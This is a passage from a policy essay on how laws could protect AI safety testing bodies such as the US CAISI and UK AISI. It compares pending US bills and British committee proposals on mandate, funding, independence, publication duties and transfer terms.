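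Nuclear power is the classic example of separating regulation from promotion. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The separation has lasted half a century, but the pressure to promote the industry came back. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

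Rewording a mandate protects safety less than changing who does the work. In 1996 Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties, but the agency still relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

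Neither American bill separates safety work from promoting AI. The AI Security and Innovation Act makes continued American leadership in AI one of the center's three basic activities. The Great American AI Act draft was worse, because it tasked the center with speeding up AI adoption and gave it 27 duties, including listing high-priority occupations for job training. A director with that many duties could neglect dangerous models for years and still report plenty of work on the others.

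Separation reduces a safety body's access to information and its influence, consistent with the case for integration. Moving CAISI to another department would also take it away from NIST's measurement scientists. A move to the Energy Department might bring some benefits in return, since the department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer.

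### A leader who is hard to dismiss

A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, lets the head of a safety body deliver unwelcome findings without expecting to be dismissed for them. This mostly protects influence. The removal of Collin Burns after four days at CAISI shows how little protection there is now. Neither bill would add any, because each only has the commerce secretary appoint a director.

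American courts limit Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had that protection during a five-year term until 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove a lone director at will. In 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of independent boards while their lawsuits continued. Congress may have more room to protect an official such as CAISI's director, who ranks below a cabinet secretary and doesn't regulate anyone. The legal case for that protection would be weaker if the director gained the power to block a model.

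Britain has fewer legal obstacles. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent forecasts of the public finances. Parliament could give AISI's director the same protection.

Protection from removal ends when the protected official leaves. Richard Cordray, the consumer bureau's first director, resigned in November 2017 while the original protection was still in force, and Trump put Mulvaney, a longstanding critic of the bureau, in charge. A government can also leave the post to an acting head, as the US has done at CAISI since July 2026, or move the best staff elsewhere. A good statute would therefore limit how long an acting head may serve and specify who takes over.

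Protecting a director from dismissal also makes a bad one hard to remove, and a minister who can't dismiss the director may stop inviting them to meetings.

### Publishing and answering

This feature requires the safety body to publish its findings by a set date, and a named official to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons. It protects the body's influence on decisions, which the other features do little to protect.

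America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days. The board has long reported that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body without enforcement powers, though its staff choose what to recommend and may avoid proposals they expect to be rejected. Acceptance can also come very late. Around 1970, the board began calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. American railways finished installing them in 2020, after Congress had made them compulsory.

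Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish an evaluation. A White House official who didn't want a report published could pressure the director, as officials did in June 2026, without asking anyone to break the law. The center would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. The Great American AI Act draft required the center to publish periodic summaries of audits, along with its own responses, but it didn't require the commerce secretary or the companies to respond to the center.

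Another clause in both texts could matter more. The director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and may send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. If this had been law in June, the White House would have had to include CAISI when it planned the new testing framework. This clause fits Ocasio's account of attention better than the others do.

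Publication can reduce a safety body's access, because companies share less when they expect it to be published. It can also help attackers, though publishing only a short verdict and giving the details to a few legislators in confidence would mostly prevent this. Officials can still evade the duty to respond by replying late or with phrases such as "we note this recommendation", so someone outside the government has to track the replies.

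### Terms for the transfer

The last feature is a set of terms that apply only when work changes hands. They require the old and new teams to overlap for a few months, the old team to leave usable records, a named person to take over each project, and someone to check a year or two later what happened to the projects. These terms mainly protect the range of risks covered, since small projects can disappear in a reorganisation without anyone deciding to stop them.

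Research on institutional memory suggests that written records are not enough to protect a mandate. Christopher Pollitt's article *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009) argues that frequent restructuring, rapid staff turnover and changing record systems weaken what public organisations remember, though he found the argument plausible but the evidence patchy. In *Institutional Memory as Storytelling* (2020), Jack Corbett and colleagues examined four policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They concluded that much of what governments remember consists of stories told by people, many of whom work outside the department concerned.

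An AI testing team's written records would include raw results, failed methods and the terms on which each company gave access. Its unwritten knowledge might include the fact that one company's engineers answer questions quickly while another's need a call from the minister. A new team can read the records, but it usually learns the rest from a colleague, which is the best reason to pay for an overlap between the two teams. An overlap is expensive, since keeping forty people on for three extra months means paying for ten more staff-years.

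Naming a successor for each project is easier. It might have saved the AGI Readiness team's projects at OpenAI, which outsiders can no longer trace. The House task force on AI in the previous Congress is a better example. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the plan to put CAISI into law builds on the task force's recommendations. Obernolte had co-led the task force, so its recommendations already had a sponsor when it ended.

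The AI Security and Innovation Act includes little about transfers. It allows the commerce secretary to study whether to move CAISI out of NIST, but doesn't require the study or set terms for a move. It also doesn't specify who would keep the center's test results if the law expired after five years.

### The American bills compared

The two bills whose clauses on the center appear above would protect it as follows.

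| Feature | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in law | For five years | For three years |
| Money | $20 million a year authorised | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees in a separate account |
| Separation | Inside NIST; American leadership is one of its aims | In the Commerce Department; faster adoption is one of its aims |
| Leader | No fixed term or protection from dismissal | No fixed term or protection from dismissal |
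| Publication | Optional | Summaries of audits required |
| Transfer | An optional study of a move | Nothing |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly preserve what exists. It expressly gives CAISI no power to regulate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the act would let CAISI do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Stability could still be valuable, especially for hiring people who don't want to join an office that the next secretary might close.

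Later proposals focus on power over companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as they stood on 4 December. The earlier drafts show how far the debate moved in six months.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Power to stop a model | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, if the company agrees | None | Left alone | Approved in committee on 25 June |
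| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors, as well as CAISI | Courts can order compliance with the Act | Overrides many on model development | Discussion draft of 2 June; parts became separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary can suspend development or release | Overrides new ones on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Introduced on 23 July |
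| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent auditors | The government can block dangerous models | Stronger ones stay | Put forward by Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors | No release without approval | Stronger ones stay | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary can block release | Stronger ones stay | Discussion draft of 2 December |

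The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the first FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, partly in response to anger over that act's treatment of state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the first FRONTIER Act's duties varied with the size of the developer. Trahan's revised version no longer has Obernolte's formal support, though the two are still talking.

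The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. They also note that most of it, apart from the power to issue emergency orders, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those rules would begin in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. A new administration hostile to the law could then take over before the law's supporters had made much use of it. MacDonald and McGrath's work on deadlines suggests starting much sooner.

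None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on that bill after the committee's vote. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, stressed that it brings in "an outside set of eyes" and leaves room for state safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

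### A separate regulator for Britain

British ministers have moved more slowly than American legislators. According to UK Parliament records, when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the technology department replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Two parliamentary committees have since called for more.

The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026. The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work. The regulator it proposes would therefore cover some of the harms that AISI stopped examining in 2025.

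The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and deals more directly with frontier AI. The MPs praised AISI's expertise but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in British protection, among them:

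- no legal power to get access to models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a release;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. AISI would keep studying models, and the regulator would decide what companies must do about the results. Ministers had not introduced an AI bill by early December. The government normally has two months to answer a committee, which gives it until mid-January.

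In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the previous government opposed creating a single AI regulator and preferred that existing regulators weigh safety against their duties on growth. The same speaker praised AISI and was pleased that Labour had kept it. There may therefore be wider support for protecting the institute than for regulating the companies it tests, and ministers could protect it without waiting for agreement on regulation.

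The committee's inquiry shows that Parliament can question AISI in public without a new law. The MPs had struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI over the summer. On 13 October the institute gave evidence in public, after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and current representatives of four AI companies had done so, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). If AISI had a legal duty to appear every year, such hearings would depend less on one chair's persistence.

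### What protection can cost

A law that defines in detail what is dangerous may become outdated. The Great American AI Act draft defined a frontier model partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below that threshold. The AI Security and Innovation Act avoids this by letting the center write and update the definition, but a hostile director can use that flexibility to narrow the center's remit. A sensible compromise would set a minimum list of dangers in law, let the director add to it, and require a new law to remove anything.

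A weak law can also use up the political will for a stronger one. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was, and could block better rules for years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, similarly thought the Great American AI Act would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws, though he considered it the best federal framework proposed up to July. Legislators seem to have listened, since the three main bills now leave stronger state laws in place.

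Independence is a harder problem because an institute with a protected director and its own building might lose influence within government. AISI has had influence without legal protection, partly through personal links like Jade Leung's, and according to Transformer it has closer ties to other agencies than CAISI has. But access that depends on a few people can disappear when one of them resigns. It is probably better to protect the director's job and the right to publish while leaving staff free to work inside ministers' offices.

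Companies may stop cooperating with testers who can punish them. They now let testers examine models with the safeguards removed, which they might not do for a regulator. The AI Security and Innovation Act would reassure them by barring federal, state and local governments from using what a company shares with the center to regulate the related activity. That would encourage companies to be frank, but officials who learned of a serious danger might have to find separate evidence before acting on it.

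Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator pays for the scheme but doesn't run it. The separate regulator that British MPs want would allow something similar for AI, though AISI should have to tell the regulator about any imminent danger, however it found out.

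The objection also assumes that voluntary cooperation works well when it matters most, which is doubtful after the trouble AISI had over Mythos 5.1 and the EU AI Office had over the summer's incidents. Compulsory powers may reduce what friendly companies routinely share, but they matter much more when a company has something to hide or a foreign government has told it not to help.

Most of the American bills rely on private auditors, which would avoid some of this conflict but create another, since an auditor that is too strict may lose customers. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an auditing industry from nothing.

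### One design against three threats

Suppose a legislature combined the features like this:

- The law orders a testing body to examine every frontier model for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and for loss of control. The director may add other dangers.
- Fees and a multi-year budget go into an account that the body alone can use.
- No minister responsible for promoting AI controls it.
- The director serves six years, and a legislative committee must consent to any dismissal.
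- The body publishes a short verdict on each model, and a named minister must reply within 60 days.
- Any transfer requires three months' overlap, a list of who will take over each project, and an outside review after two years.

In America, this design protects best against a change of government. In 2025 Lutnick rewrote the institute's remit without a vote. Under this law, he could have changed its name and emphasized innovation in public, but staff would still have had to test for loss of control. A new president whose party controlled Congress could get the law repealed, and Lewis's work on changes of party suggests this is a real danger. The protection is weaker in Britain, where a prime minister with a secure majority can usually change a statute within months. The main obstacle would be having to defend the change in Parliament, which is still more than Kyle faced when he dropped bias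 from AISI's work.

A ring-fenced safety budget and a legal duty to test can leave research exposed to budget cuts. Suppose the body has £60 million a year and spends £40 million on the tests the law requires and £20 million on research into controlling future models. If the government cuts the total by a quarter, to £45 million, the compulsory tests still take £40 million and research falls to £5 million, a cut of three-quarters. Both protections have worked, since all the money still goes on safety and the body still runs the required tests. But together they have left research to take the whole cut, and research is the work that tends to suffer under the multitask model.

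Reserving a third of the budget for research would leave £30 million for tests and give research £15 million. The body would have to skip some models or test them less thoroughly. It should have to publish which models it skipped and which it tested less thoroughly, so that legislators can see the effect of their budget cut.

A hostile parent body is the most difficult of the three, because it rarely has to break a rule to obstruct the safety body. It may control the building, the computing contracts, the lawyers and the approval of new staff, and it can delay any of these for a plausible reason. The separate account and the director's right to complain to a legislative committee would help, as would letting the safety body hire its own staff and buy its own computing power. If the parent refuses to act on a finding, the minister at least has to explain why in writing.

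Informal decisions, like those about Anthropic's models in June 2026, would remain largely out of reach, because a legal right to attend official meetings does little when the decision is made in a phone call. The verdict would still be published, and the minister would have 60 days to answer it. If the danger had been real and the decision wrong, the model might have been in use for most of that time.
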